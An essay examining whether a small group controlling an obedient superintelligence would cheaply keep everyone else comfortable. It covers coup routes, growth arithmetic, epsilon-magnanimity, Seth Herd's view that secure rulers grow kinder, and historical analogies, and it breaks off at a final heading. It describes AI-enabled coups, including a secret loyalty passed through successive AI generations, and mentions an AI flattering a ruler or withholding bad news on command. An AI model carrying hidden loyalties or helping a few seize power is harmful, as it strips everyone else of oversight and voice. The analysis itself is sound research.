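# Would a group that controls superintelligence treat everyone else well? The argument that kindness would cost almost nothing

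## A small group, an obedient superintelligence and everyone else

The cheap-kindness argument is about how people would live if a handful of people controlled an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human organisation, and everyone else had no say in its use. Many writers on AI expect this to go badly for everyone else. According to the argument, there is reason for hope because the AI would make its owners so rich that they could keep all of humanity in comfort at a cost they would hardly notice. Slight altruism, a willingness to spend a tiny share of one's resources on the welfare of others, would be enough. The argument appears mostly in essays and online discussions, usually as a reply to the fear that automation will leave most people destitute.

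Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at almost every task. An obedient AI does what the people in charge of it intend, even if that harms others. The controllers are the person or small group whose instructions the superintelligence follows. The outsiders are everyone else, who have no say over it and no means of resisting it. The argument sets aside the open question of whether engineers can build an obedient superintelligence. No such system exists yet, but capabilities at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to an estimate by the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

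### How a small group could gain control

In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describes three ways for power to concentrate: a seizure of power, runaway wealth, and a decline in the public's ability to understand what is going on. Experts disagree about which matters most, and Hadshar worries mainly about combinations of them.

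Seizing power is hard today because even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI could end that dependence. A head of state could insist that military AI put their orders above the law. The chief executive of an AI company could have its systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on in turn, until machines loyal to one person were running a national army. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design their own weapons and hack into other people's. They would not need to automate a whole army first, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Afterwards the new ruler could replace even close allies with machines.

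A small group could keep getting richer relative to everyone else without a coup. If AI does the work, the income that now goes to workers will go to the owners of the machines. The essay *dos capital* quotes a prediction by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell that once labour is no longer a bottleneck, the share of all income going to robot-owners "will rise to 1". The essay points out that inequality would grow without limit only if governments never redistributed much and kept respecting property claims of any size. Hadshar considers a narrower version, in which one company or country keeps a monopoly on the best AI and outgrows the rest of the world until it has more than 99% of all resources. She sees many complications, but does not rule it out.

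Almost everyone would lose from either development, so one would expect people to unite to stop it, but they may fail to if they cannot see it coming. Events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, and the AI advisers that people come to rely on for news and judgement could favour the companies that built them. Powerful people could also deceive the public. Hadshar doubts that confusion alone would be enough for a few people to gain control, and she does not treat any of this as inevitable, since rival developers may catch up and existing laws may prove strong enough to spread the gains.

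### Why outsiders would depend on goodwill

Ordinary people have rarely had to rely on rulers' kindness alone, because rulers have needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) trace much of what states do for their citizens to this need. States want their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to educate its people and, in time, to extend political rights to them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and its leaders have to think about uprisings and coups.

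An obedient superintelligence would remove these reasons. Machines would produce the output and the tax revenue. Today a government has to avoid antagonising the part of the population that supplies its soldiers and police, and individual soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. Neither restraint applies to an automated force. Revolt has been the last resort of people without other means, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. Strikes would fail because people without jobs have no work to withhold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar calls labour a "nonseizable" good, because a government can lock a worker up but cannot take the ability to work and use it without the worker. She regards the loss of that leverage as the main reason to think that power might become very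 concentrated.

Countries that rely on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government stops needing its taxpayers. Political scientists call them rentier states, and their governments tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception, rich in oil but firmly democratic. This may be because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, or because it never depended on oil as heavily. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue, against 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. One country isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If it is the second, the prospects are poor, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue eventually to come from AI. The comparison is also better evidence about political voice than about living standards, since a government can ignore its citizens' opinions and still pay them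 well.

If a small group controlled a superintelligence, everyone else would be in a weaker position than the subjects of any oil state, whose rulers still need people to guard it and keep it running. Outsiders would have nothing to sell to the group or threaten it with, so they would receive only what it chose to give them.

### The argument in five steps

One argument is that the group would share with everyone else anyway, because doing so would cost it almost nothing. A LessWrong reader made this argument in a comment on the post *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, while unsure how far to believe it. The reader reasoned that AI will bring unimaginable wealth, and that at least some of the people who end up with a large part of it will be at least a little altruistic. Surely they would give up perhaps a millionth of what they had rather than watch the worst humanitarian catastrophe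 in history.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more cheerful version in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander jokes that the worst anyone could face under oligarchs is owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander was writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear missing their last chance to get rich. He explained afterwards, in *Open Thread 415*, that he does take coups and oligarchy seriously, but more as threats to freedom and democracy than to anyone's standard of living. Hadshar lists material abundance among the reasons a future of concentrated power might still turn out all right, but she adds that this would depend on what the powerful chose to allow, and says she does not find the case particularly compelling.

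Without the moons, the argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence makes economic output vast.
2. Good lives for all the outsiders would take only a tiny share of that output.
3. The controllers care at least slightly about the outsiders.
4. Nothing else the controllers want outweighs that slight care.
5. So the outsiders live well.

### Which objection attacks which premise

Premise 1 is a forecast, and it could be wrong if AI turns out less powerful than its developers expect. It could also come true too late for some people. Alexander concedes that workers whose industries AI disrupts early may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to help them. The boldest versions of the premise extend beyond Earth to the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy, including Alexander's galaxies, that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use.

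Premise 2 is mostly arithmetic, since any fixed standard of comfort takes up a smaller share of total resources as the total grows. The dispute is about what a good life includes. Providing everyone else with food, medicine and a large house may take only a small share of the controllers' resources, but they can't give others a say in how the world is run and still be in sole control.

Critics who expect indifference dispute premise 3. Hadshar notes that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them very little. On LessWrong, one commenter expected callousness and the abuse of power to far outweigh altruism, particularly where the powerless belong to a different group from the powerful. When the first reader suggested that a few kind controllers might set up sanctuaries, the commenter asked why all the poor would end up there rather than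 under someone less altruistic. If the controllers divide the outsiders among themselves, one generous controller cannot save everybody. A coup is also likely to favour people who want power badly, and Hadshar suspects that such people are more prone to sadism and a lack of empathy.

Premise 4 has the most opponents. One point in its favour is that most personal wants have diminishing returns. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first did, and a thousandth adds almost nothing. Controllers who want only comfort and pleasure for themselves would soon have more than they could enjoy, and even a faint wish to help others would then face little competition from their other wants.

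Some aims have linear returns, which means that each further unit of resources is worth as much to its owner as the first. Someone who wants to fill the universe with as many happy people or monuments as possible can always use another galaxy. The objection from rival uses is that if a controller has an aim like this, every gift to the outsiders, however small as a share, takes resources from something the controller wants.

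Positional goods, such as rank, are a different obstacle because people value them for how they compare with what others have, so growth cannot give everyone more of them at once. Alexander grants that a person with a moon might still resent a neighbour whose moon is 20% bigger. By the same logic, a controller who cares about standing above other people might dislike seeing the outsiders live lavishly, even if it took no resources from the controller. The objection from status is therefore harder to answer with abundance than the one from rival uses.

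Fear can also outweigh kindness. If several groups controlled superintelligence, each might suspect that the others meant to destroy it, and a group that believes its survival is at stake will hold on to resources it could otherwise spare. A single ruler might fear the outsiders, even though they are assumed to be powerless.

A further objection is that the premises could all be true for a few years and then stop being true, while the conclusion covers whole lives and perhaps many generations. Another LessWrong commenter thought that good intentions might last for a time, but that after some years or decades the controllers would begin to ask why they were supporting so many people they did not need. The outsiders would have no way to hold the controllers to the original arrangement.

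Some writers make a similar claim about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend and that no human group controls. They suggest that if such an AI cared about humans even slightly, it might spare them and let them live in comfort, because doing so would use only a tiny part of the cosmic endowment.

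## The case that slight altruism would be enough

Scott Alexander wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* in January 2026 to mock a worry that was spreading in Silicon Valley. The worry was that AI would soon freeze everyone's position in society, so anyone who failed to get rich in the next few years would belong to a "permanent underclass". Alexander traces the idea to essays by Laine, by Bear, and by Trammell and Patel, and notes that the people spreading it were not poor.

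Alexander considers rule by oligarchs unlikely. He compares it to a narrow shoreline between an ocean of futures in which AI destroys everybody and a continent of futures with plenty for all. He offers the moon in only a couple of sentences, as consolation for readers who do end up under oligarchs. Most of the essay advises readers to stop chasing money and do something worth remembering. If humanity settles millions of galaxies, he reasons, a vast number of historians will study the few people who lived at the start, and even a small kindness could earn lasting fame.

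In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander conceded that he had got the tone of his earlier post wrong, and he explained his argument more fully without the jokes. He argues that if AI does not transform the economy, people will keep their jobs and no permanent underclass will form, at least not for this reason. If AI does transform it, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million once the economy had grown 100-fold, which he calls the scale of the Industrial Revolution. People without savings would need some redistribution, but after 100-fold growth, 1% of wealth would keep everyone as well off as they are now. After millionfold growth, which he associates with settling the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Many of the people getting rich from AI have also shown an interest in giving money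 away, so Alexander expects redistribution to reach the level he thinks necessary.

Much of this reasoning fails if a small group controls a superintelligence and nobody else has any say. An outsider's shares would be worth something only if the controllers chose to honour them. The 25% that passes through government is also a poor guide, because it comes from a state whose citizens can vote and whose economy runs on their work. Charity is the better comparison. If the controllers gave outsiders 2% of their income, that would be twice the share needed in Alexander's calculation after 100-fold growth, and 20,000 times the share needed after millionfold growth.

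### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea predates the moons example by about ten years. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) asked which policies would matter more in a world with superintelligence than they do now. Part of their answer concerns "resource-satiable" values, which are aims that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely, such as feeding everyone.

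They give the example of a government planner who cares a lot about shoppers who want cheap meat and only a little about farm animals. While the country is fairly poor, the planner allows factory farming because it keeps prices down. As the country gets richer, higher meat prices matter less, and eventually the planner decides to discourage factory farming. A planner who cared more about animals would have acted sooner, but in a rich enough country the strength of the concern hardly matters, as long as the planner has some. A planner with no concern for animals would never act.

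The same reasoning applies to foreign aid. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so wealthy that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. In a world of such abundance, they argue, making sure that the average level of altruism isn't zero is more important than raising it. Whether the state gives 0.1% or 10% may not matter much, but it matters enormously that it gives something. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

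This is the strongest form of the argument because it does not require the controllers to be good people. They could be vain, greedy and mostly interested in themselves, as long as they preferred that the outsiders live well and would give up a tiny fraction of their resources for it. Bostrom and colleagues presented epsilon-magnanimity as something for policymakers to secure, not as a prediction. They also limited it to aims that nobody directly opposes and that lose out only because resources are scarce. Growth, however large, would not help the outsiders if a controller wanted them to be poor.

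*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) reached a similar conclusion by a different route. The title refers to a Pareto improvement, which in economics is a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, asked his audience to imagine two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. If each starts with half a unit, the total grows by 50%, and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had before. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the same split gives the other party 100 units, 200 times its original holding. In Drexler's imagined future, even the poorest people have orbital spacecraft, though they still rank below the billionaires, who have starships.

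Drexler also considered how much the greedy party gains by taking everything. He assumed that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. After thousandfold growth, an equal split gives each party about ten doublings over its starting resources. Seizing the other half adds only one more. On the same assumption, a party that owned everything and gave away 1% would lose about a seventieth of a doubling. This supports the claim that controllers with diminishing returns would hardly notice the gift.

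However, Drexler expected people to share out of caution rather than kindness. He argued that the risk of losing a fight outweighs the small extra gain from trying to take everything. That reasoning applies to rivals who can hurt each other, but it gives controllers no reason to share with outsiders who cannot resist. Any sharing with those outsiders would therefore depend on altruism.

The researcher Carl Shulman applied the argument to taxes and pensions in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of work that people do.) Governments already spend a noticeable part of national output, about half in some countries. Shulman reasoned that if they kept doing so while output grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold, people could be hundreds of times richer on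 average. With resources from space, something like a state pension could pay for what only billionaires can buy today. He said citizens would need either to keep some political influence or to have leaders willing to spend a modest portion of the wealth on them, though only the second is possible for outsiders.

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI rely on a state that can tax and has a reason to. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for redistributing income to everyone, but leaves aside how the state would raise the money. The argument that slight altruism would be enough is meant for a worse situation, in which nobody can make the owners pay.

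Laine's *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one of the essays behind the meme Alexander was mocking, had already accepted the point about money. Laine imagines America's billionaires spending 1% of their wealth on people in other countries. After that wealth had doubled 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, the 1% would be enough to give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If the economy were doubling every few months, this would not take long. Laine worried mainly about a society in which the same people stay on top forever and ordinary people have lost all leverage. He added that even material comfort could be at risk if growth were slower, or if the arrival of powerful AI stripped much of the world of its power.

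Alexander replied to Laine a year before the moon essay, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He accepted that a little redistribution, together with private charity, might let even the poor "live like kings". So he and Laine largely agree about living standards in a very rich world. They disagree more about how likely a permanent ruling class is and how to respond to that prospect.

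### What share of output the gift would take

A short calculation produces Alexander's percentages and shows when they hold. Let Y be the world's total output today and P its population, so that the average person's share is Y/P. At some later date, output has grown by a factor of G, to G × Y, and the population by a factor of n, to n × P. Suppose the controllers want everyone to live on m times today's average. The cost is m × (Y/P) × (n × P), which simplifies to m × n × Y. Dividing this by the new total output, G × Y, gives the share of output that the gift takes, s:

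s = m × n / G

The table works through four cases, first with today's population and then with ten times as many people.

| Living standard, as a multiple of today's average (m) | Growth in output (G) | Share needed with today's population | Share needed with ten times the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
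| 100 | 100 | 100% | Impossible |

With today's population, the two cases in which m is 1 are Alexander's. They are less generous than they may sound to a reader in a rich country. In the figures Bostrom and colleagues use, world output in 2017 was about $17,000 per person, adjusted for differences in prices. A gift equal to today's whole output could give everyone that average or keep each person, rich or poor, at their present standard of living, but it could not give everyone the standard of living of a comfortable American.

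A hundred times today's average is about $1.7 million a year each, which is closer to the lavish life described in the argument. Providing it would cost the controllers 0.01% of what they have after millionfold growth, but everything they have after 100-fold growth. With 100-fold growth, even ten times today's average would take 10% of all output, and giving that much away requires more than slight altruism.

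The gift is therefore trivial only if G is far larger than m × n. Someone willing to give up at most a thousandth of their resources would make the gift only if G were at least 1,000 times m × n. For a lavish standard and a constant population, that means growth of at least 100,000 times.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a case between these extremes. They calculate that the world economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, depending on how one adjusts for prices, for 5% of its output to provide everyone with $40,000 a year. The formula gives nearly the same result, since $40,000 is between 2.4 and 3.6 times the average. Their calculation covers only the cash, but the package they describe also includes futuristic healthcare and entertainment, which would have to be very cheap to fit within the same 5%.

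### How much growth the argument needs

Sunlight gives a rough idea of how large G could become. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman put humanity's energy use at around 10 trillion watts. About 20,000 times as much solar energy reaches the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% or 10% of it would provide around a million watts per person, roughly a thousand times what people use now. The Earth can radiate away only so much waste heat, so an economy that kept expanding would eventually have to move into space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much capacity as the Earth.

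If output grew only in step with energy use, an economy confined to the Earth would have a G of about 1,000. Giving everyone today's average living standard would then take 0.1% of output, but giving them a hundred times that would take 10%. Lavish lives for everyone would take a negligible share of output only once industry had spread well beyond the planet. But output could grow faster than energy use, because better technology gets more from each watt. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so a million watts per person could in principle power 50,000 equally efficient artificial minds for each person alive. It is uncertain how much those minds would raise living standards, but an economy on Earth could plausibly grow by far more than a thousand times.

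The cosmic endowment is far larger still. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of between 10^18 and 10^20 reachable stars. Giving each of today's 8 billion people a star would use at most about eight billionths of them. But travel between galaxies takes millions of years even near the speed of light, so resources from distant galaxies can't reach anyone who needs food or medicine this century. People alive when the controllers take over would have to rely on growth within the solar system.

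Some things do not become more plentiful. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* observes that land on Earth and genuine old works of art would soar in value if humanity spread through space. The formula, however, treats a living standard as a bundle of goods that machines can make more of. A controller might find it easier to give someone a moon than to let them keep a house by the sea that another controller wanted.

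How soon this growth could happen also matters. A 100-fold increase takes about seven doublings, and a millionfold increase takes about twenty. Bostrom and colleagues note that world output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, seven doublings would take about 245 years. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that an economy run by human-level machine minds could double every year or even every month. At one doubling a year, the 100-fold increase would take about seven years and the millionfold increase about twenty.

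Until then, supporting everyone would be expensive. On the day the controllers take over, G is 1, and supporting everyone at today's average would take all output. After three doublings it would still take an eighth. A bare minimum, say a tenth of today's average, would cost 10% of output on the first day and a little over 1% after three doublings. For workers whose jobs disappear early, Alexander recommends having savings to get through the transition. He expects their suffering to be temporary, though it might affect a very large number of people and last longer than their money does. If outsiders had lost both their jobs and any secure claim to their savings, supporting them would require much more altruism in the first few years than later, when it would cost almost nothing.

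### What happens if the population grows

The formula also shows that population growth can undo the effect of economic growth. If output and population both grow a million times, giving everyone today's average again costs 100% of output. Twenty doublings of the population are enough. These would take human families many centuries at roughly recent rates, but technology could shorten that. Alexander imagines artificial wombs and robot nannies that would let one person have thousands or even millions of children. He concludes that any society that pays everyone a basic income would have to limit how many children a person could have at public expense.

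Digital people could multiply even faster, because an upload (a running digital copy of a person's mind) can be duplicated quickly. Bostrom and colleagues point out that rich countries today let parents have as many children as they like and support children whose parents can't. This works because raising a child is slow and most people want only a few. If anyone could create a million new minds in an afternoon, the system would soon collapse. In the worst case, average income would fall to the minimum needed to keep a mind running. Economists call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who feared that population would always outgrow the food supply.

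There are ways to prevent this. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who wanted to create a new mind might first have to set aside enough money to support it. Society could also allow some new minds without such a deposit, as long as the population did not grow faster than the economy. Another option would be to limit the gift to people who are alive when superintelligence arrives, which would keep n close to 1 indefinitely. Recipients could have as many descendants as they liked, but would have to support them from their own share. Bostrom and colleagues think the people alive at that time should share in the benefits of superintelligence because its creation put them at risk.

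Digital people might also need far fewer resources than biological ones. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the cosmic endowment could sustain around 10^35 biological human lives, or at least 10^58 digital minds. If a good digital life needs only a minute fraction of the resources of a biological one, the population could grow enormously before it used a noticeable share of the total. But it could not grow without limit, so somebody would have to decide who may create new people, and if outsiders have no say, that would be the controllers. Keeping outsiders comfortable over many generations would therefore take only a small share of resources if the controllers, or people acting for them, also limited how many outsiders there are.

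### Why one generous controller might be enough

So far the calculation has treated the controllers as if they decided together, but they do not have to. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a future could be epsilon-magnanimous because many people with different values each had some influence, or because one extremely powerful person was slightly generous. In the second case, the other controllers could be completely indifferent.

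The smaller the share a donor gives away, the more of the economy they must own. If one controller owns a share f of all output and gives away a share g of that, the gift is large enough when f × g is at least m × n / G. Alexander's joke about Amodei can serve as a test, with g at 10% and the population constant. After millionfold growth, Amodei could keep everyone at today's average if he owned one part in 100,000 of the world economy, or at a hundred times that average if he owned a thousandth. After only 100-fold growth, he would need to own a tenth of the world economy to provide today's average, and even owning all of it would not let him provide a hundred times as much. The example therefore works for an economy that has spread through the solar system, provided that the donor keeps the promise, but it is much weaker for an economy that has grown only as much as a second Industrial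 Revolution would allow.

An owner with a smaller share would have to give away a larger fraction of it. Someone who owned one part in 10,000 of an economy a million times the size of today's would have to give up everything to pay for everyone to live at a hundred times today's average. A single altruistic controller may therefore be ruined by an expense that the group could easily share.

The other controllers also have to allow the gift. They might do so out of indifference, since the donor would be spending only their own resources. In his reply to Laine, Alexander suggests that rulers of different colony worlds might even compete for subjects by offering better living conditions, with people free to choose among them or stay on Earth. But outsiders would need permission to leave, and a ruler who saw them as property, or who feared that the donor was building a following, could refuse.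 Outsiders also could not defend what they received, so the donor would have to protect them if another controller wanted to take it.

Dividing control among more people therefore makes it more likely that someone will provide for the outsiders, but also more likely that someone will prevent it. Suppose that each controller independently has a 30% chance of being generous enough to fund everyone. A single ruler would then provide for the outsiders only 30% of the time, but the chance of at least one donor among ten controllers is about 97%. Now suppose that each also has a 5% chance of being both willing and able to stop such a gift. The chance that none of the ten would stop it is only about 60%. These numbers are invented, and people who seize power together probably resemble one another more than this assumes. But the example shows why it matters so much whether most controllers would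 be indifferent to the outsiders or hostile to them, since one donor is enough if the others are indifferent, but not if a sufficiently powerful controller opposes the gift.

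## The case that secure power would make rulers kinder, and the fears that could stop it

Whether anyone would provide for the outsiders depends on what the controllers are like once they have won. Seth Herd (2026) argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that power nobody could take away would probably improve the people who hold it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) He disputes the usual assumption that power corrupts, and blames competition for power instead. Herd writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, and published the essay alongside a written debate with another user, who expects an AI-assisted ruler to treat everyone else terribly.

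### Why Herd expects secure rulers to be kind

Herd starts from the claim that nearly everyone is "basically good", meaning that they wish others more good than ill. He includes most people whom psychologists class as psychopaths. He expects the powerful to be only somewhat worse than average. They usually care for their children and pets, and many attempt charitable work.

He explains why such people have so often ruled cruelly. Rulers wanted wealth, and the usual way to get more of it was to take it from their subjects. Flattering advisers and dishonest officials kept rulers ignorant of the effects of their policies. Rulers were also afraid, because a monarch who lost the throne might be tortured and killed along with their whole family.

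An obedient superintelligence would remove all of these pressures. It would make its ruler rich without anyone else's labour, tell the truth when asked and defeat any rival. The ruler could make everyone else wealthier than kings with a single instruction. Herd concludes that the ruler's treatment of other people would then depend entirely on what the ruler wanted, and that a ruler with slightly more goodwill than malice would want them to do well. Herd therefore expects minimal generosity to be the normal result, whereas Bostrom and colleagues had presented it as something for policymakers to secure.

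The last step in the argument is that rulers would have time to become kinder. Herd believes that circumstances shape people's behaviour and eventually their character. A safe and happy ruler would have centuries to think, with an honest superintelligence as an adviser. When critics called the ruler a tyrant and a buffoon, the ruler would almost certainly ask it whether they had a point. Herd doubts that many people could hold a grudge for centuries, and he thinks most would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. He expects most rulers to end up leaving others free and wanting them to flourish, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

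Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% if one powerful person gained lasting control. He gives a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible outcome, which he associates with extremely sadistic or unempathetic rulers. These ranges leave almost no chance of a mediocre future, which Herd thinks is unlikely to last because he cannot picture someone filling the universe with suburbs and never changing their mind. He calls this "an awfully weak means of reasoning". The percentages are the guesses of one person, who says he has spent limited time on the subject and found almost no other close analysis of it. Herd considers the question far too uncertain to bet the future on and would prefer to slow AI development down. He favours concentrated control only because he thinks it would be even more dangerous to give many people AI that could invent new weapons.

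### Whether history supports him

Herd's main historical example is the last decades of Russian serfdom, which he says he knows about only from asking two AI models, Fable and Sol. In his reading, nobles were selfish but rarely sadistic. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles, and some of the worst abuses came from nobles who faced ruin and took more from their peasants to save their own families.

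Historians support part of this. Bartlett (2003) explains in *Serfdom and State Power in Imperial Russia* that by the middle of the eighteenth century, landlords could buy and sell peasants who had lost almost every legal right, though the law still forbade killing them. There were notorious cases of cruelty, but Bartlett argues that landlords had no interest in ruining their peasants, because their own prosperity depended on them. This fits Herd's claim that most of the cruelty had practical motives. But it also means that landlords had a practical motive for restraint. Controllers would lack that motive, because they would lose nothing if the outsiders starved.

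The American South offers a similar warning. *The Lash and the Knout* (New York Review of Books, 1987) discusses the historian Peter Kolchin's comparison of serfdom with American slavery. Southern planters treated enslaved people somewhat more humanely as the nineteenth century went on. Humanitarian ideas were spreading, but planters also had a financial motive, because imports of enslaved people had ended and prices had risen. A group that controlled superintelligence would lack that motive, because it wouldn't have to pay to replace outsiders.

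Kolchin's comparison also shows how distance affects rulers. Nearly half of all serfs belonged to nobles who owned more than a thousand of them. Most serfs rarely saw their owner, and hired administrators ran the estates. Few of these nobles felt any fatherly responsibility for their serfs. The serfs' death rate was more than a third higher than that of slaves in the South, though a harsher climate and poorer soil contributed. Controllers would probably be at least as remote from the outsiders as these nobles were from their serfs. American planters mostly lived on their plantations and took a lively interest in the people they owned, but they also interfered more in family life and split families up more often than the nobles did.

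Serfdom didn't make the country rich either. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2018) found that provinces relying mainly on serfs lagged behind those relying on free labour, and partly caught up after abolition. A likely reason is that landlords could no longer demand more whenever peasants produced more, so peasants had more reason to work. Individual nobles may still have been right that they would lose by freeing their serfs. But a landlord who could change the terms at any time could not convincingly promise to let peasants keep what they earned, and controllers would have the same difficulty with any promise to outsiders.

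Herd's second example is the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned personally from 1885 to 1908. Herd attributes the horrors there to the rubber trade. The economists Lowes and Montero found that the rubber concessions focused entirely on extraction, with no investment in infrastructure or education, and that life under them was violent. Greed explains much of what happened.

Herd's opponent drew a different lesson. Leopold governed Belgium well while his regime was devastating the Congo, so the opponent thinks people suffer more the further their ruler's power exceeds their own. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, proposes an explanation that does not rely on racism. His summary in *Dateline Congo* is that how well leaders govern depends on how many people they have to keep happy. Leopold needed broad support in Belgium,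 so good policies served him best there, but in the Congo he needed only a few people and benefited from enriching them at everyone else's expense.

Leopold's regime hurt the Congolese in order to take something from them and share it with those who kept him in control. A ruler with a superintelligence would need even fewer supporters than Leopold did, but wouldn't necessarily treat outsiders worse. With machines to serve him, he would have nobody to pay off and little to gain from taking the outsiders' labour. Under Bueno de Mesquita's theory, the ruler would then have no reason to exploit them and no reason to help them. Their treatment would depend only on the ruler's own wishes, as Herd says.

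Those wishes could still be dangerous, because greed for rubber does not explain all the abuse in the Congo. A 2018 LSE article describes Congolese testimony in Belgian archives about sexual violence by colonial officials and sentries. Belgian officials announced a clean break when Leopold lost the colony in 1908, but *After Red Rubber* documents violence by a concession company, ruthless military repression and sexual abuse by an official in one district between then and 1914. Obedient machines would not commit such crimes on their own initiative, which helps Herd's case, but no amount of wealth would stop a controller from wanting sex or personal service from people who had no power to refuse.

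One LessWrong reader was not reassured that past rulers had motives other than sadism. The reader argued that most people feel desire and like money, and that evil people are those willing to hurt others badly for a small gain. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, and that a ruler who was not very sadistic would prefer partners who liked and respected them. This is plausible for many people, but it would not reassure the subjects of a ruler who enjoyed domination itself.

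Herd's last examples are famines and failed harvests under dictators, which he blames on incompetence. He estimates that mismanaged famines killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, depending on how one counts deaths that leaders did not want but were willing to accept. A superintelligence would have warned Mao Zedong and Nikita Khrushchev about two such failures. In 1958 Mao had Chinese citizens kill sparrows because the birds ate grain, and the insects the sparrows would have eaten then damaged the crops. Under Khrushchev, a Soviet regional party chief who had promised to triple meat production slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years.

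Mao, however, was partly responsible for his own ignorance. In 1959 he dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, the programme that led to the famine. The state went on exporting grain while peasants starved. Historians still disagree about how much Mao knew and how many deaths he was prepared to accept. A superintelligence could have told him everything, but a leader who punishes people for bringing bad news might also order an AI not to report it.

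### Whether a safe ruler would improve

A reader of the debate objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve morally because something is wrong with their lives and they can no longer distract themselves from it, and a superintelligence could provide better distractions than anyone has ever had. The reader imagined a three-year-old who got whatever they asked an AI for and faced only the difficulties they requested. That child would probably not become the best version of themselves, and the reader saw no reason to expect more of an adult with unlimited power.

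A ruler would also never have to ask for moral advice. Herd can reply that with even a small chance of asking each day, the ruler would almost certainly ask at some point over several centuries. But the reader pointed out that the ruler might first ask for some other change to their mind, after which they would never want moral advice. If such a change were twice as likely on any given day as a request for moral advice, it would come first two times out of three, however many centuries the ruler had.

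Even a ruler who did ask would get an answer shaped by the AI's developers. The reader noted that current AI models tend to share the outlook of the people who made them. A superintelligence could encourage a ruler to look for contradictions in their beliefs, as Herd hopes. It could also tell them, perhaps truthfully, that they would be happier adopting Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology the AI had invented. The ruler's morals centuries later might then depend on choices that engineers made unthinkingly.

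Herd's opponent doubted that rulers would accept an AI that argued with them, because rulers have always wanted yes-men. Herd answers that a capable superintelligence would flatter a ruler only if ordered to, and that the ruler would remember giving the order, unlike someone who deceives themselves without noticing. He thinks a person strong enough to seize control would see giving such an order as weakness. In a footnote, however, he accepts that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and says this tendency will lead rulers to tell the AI to flatter them.

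Another reader observed that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might try to control culture in order to stay admired. Herd agreed that this was a real concern, though a much milder one than the fear of torture, and argued that the easiest way to win approval is to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could use the superintelligence to make everyone admire them. He thought this need not be very harmful in itself, but many outsiders would surely disagree.

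When challenged about moral growth, Herd replied that he did not expect anyone to change their values, and that the average person's existing goodwill would be enough. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, which says that a ruler's initial values will probably matter less than decades or centuries of reflection. His reply is easier to defend because it requires only slight altruism, but it gives much less support to his hope that many rulers would eventually create something close to an ideal world.

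*AI centralization and the One Ring* accepts that many people have kind instincts but attributes much of their good behaviour to living among others who have similar power and on whom they depend. Existing goodwill might therefore not last on its own. Herd also believes that circumstances shape character, and a ruler with secure power would have no equals left who could refuse to put up with bad behaviour. Safety might improve the ruler's character, but the loss of equals might make it worse. Nobody has ever held power that secure, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

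### Why fear could outweigh kindness

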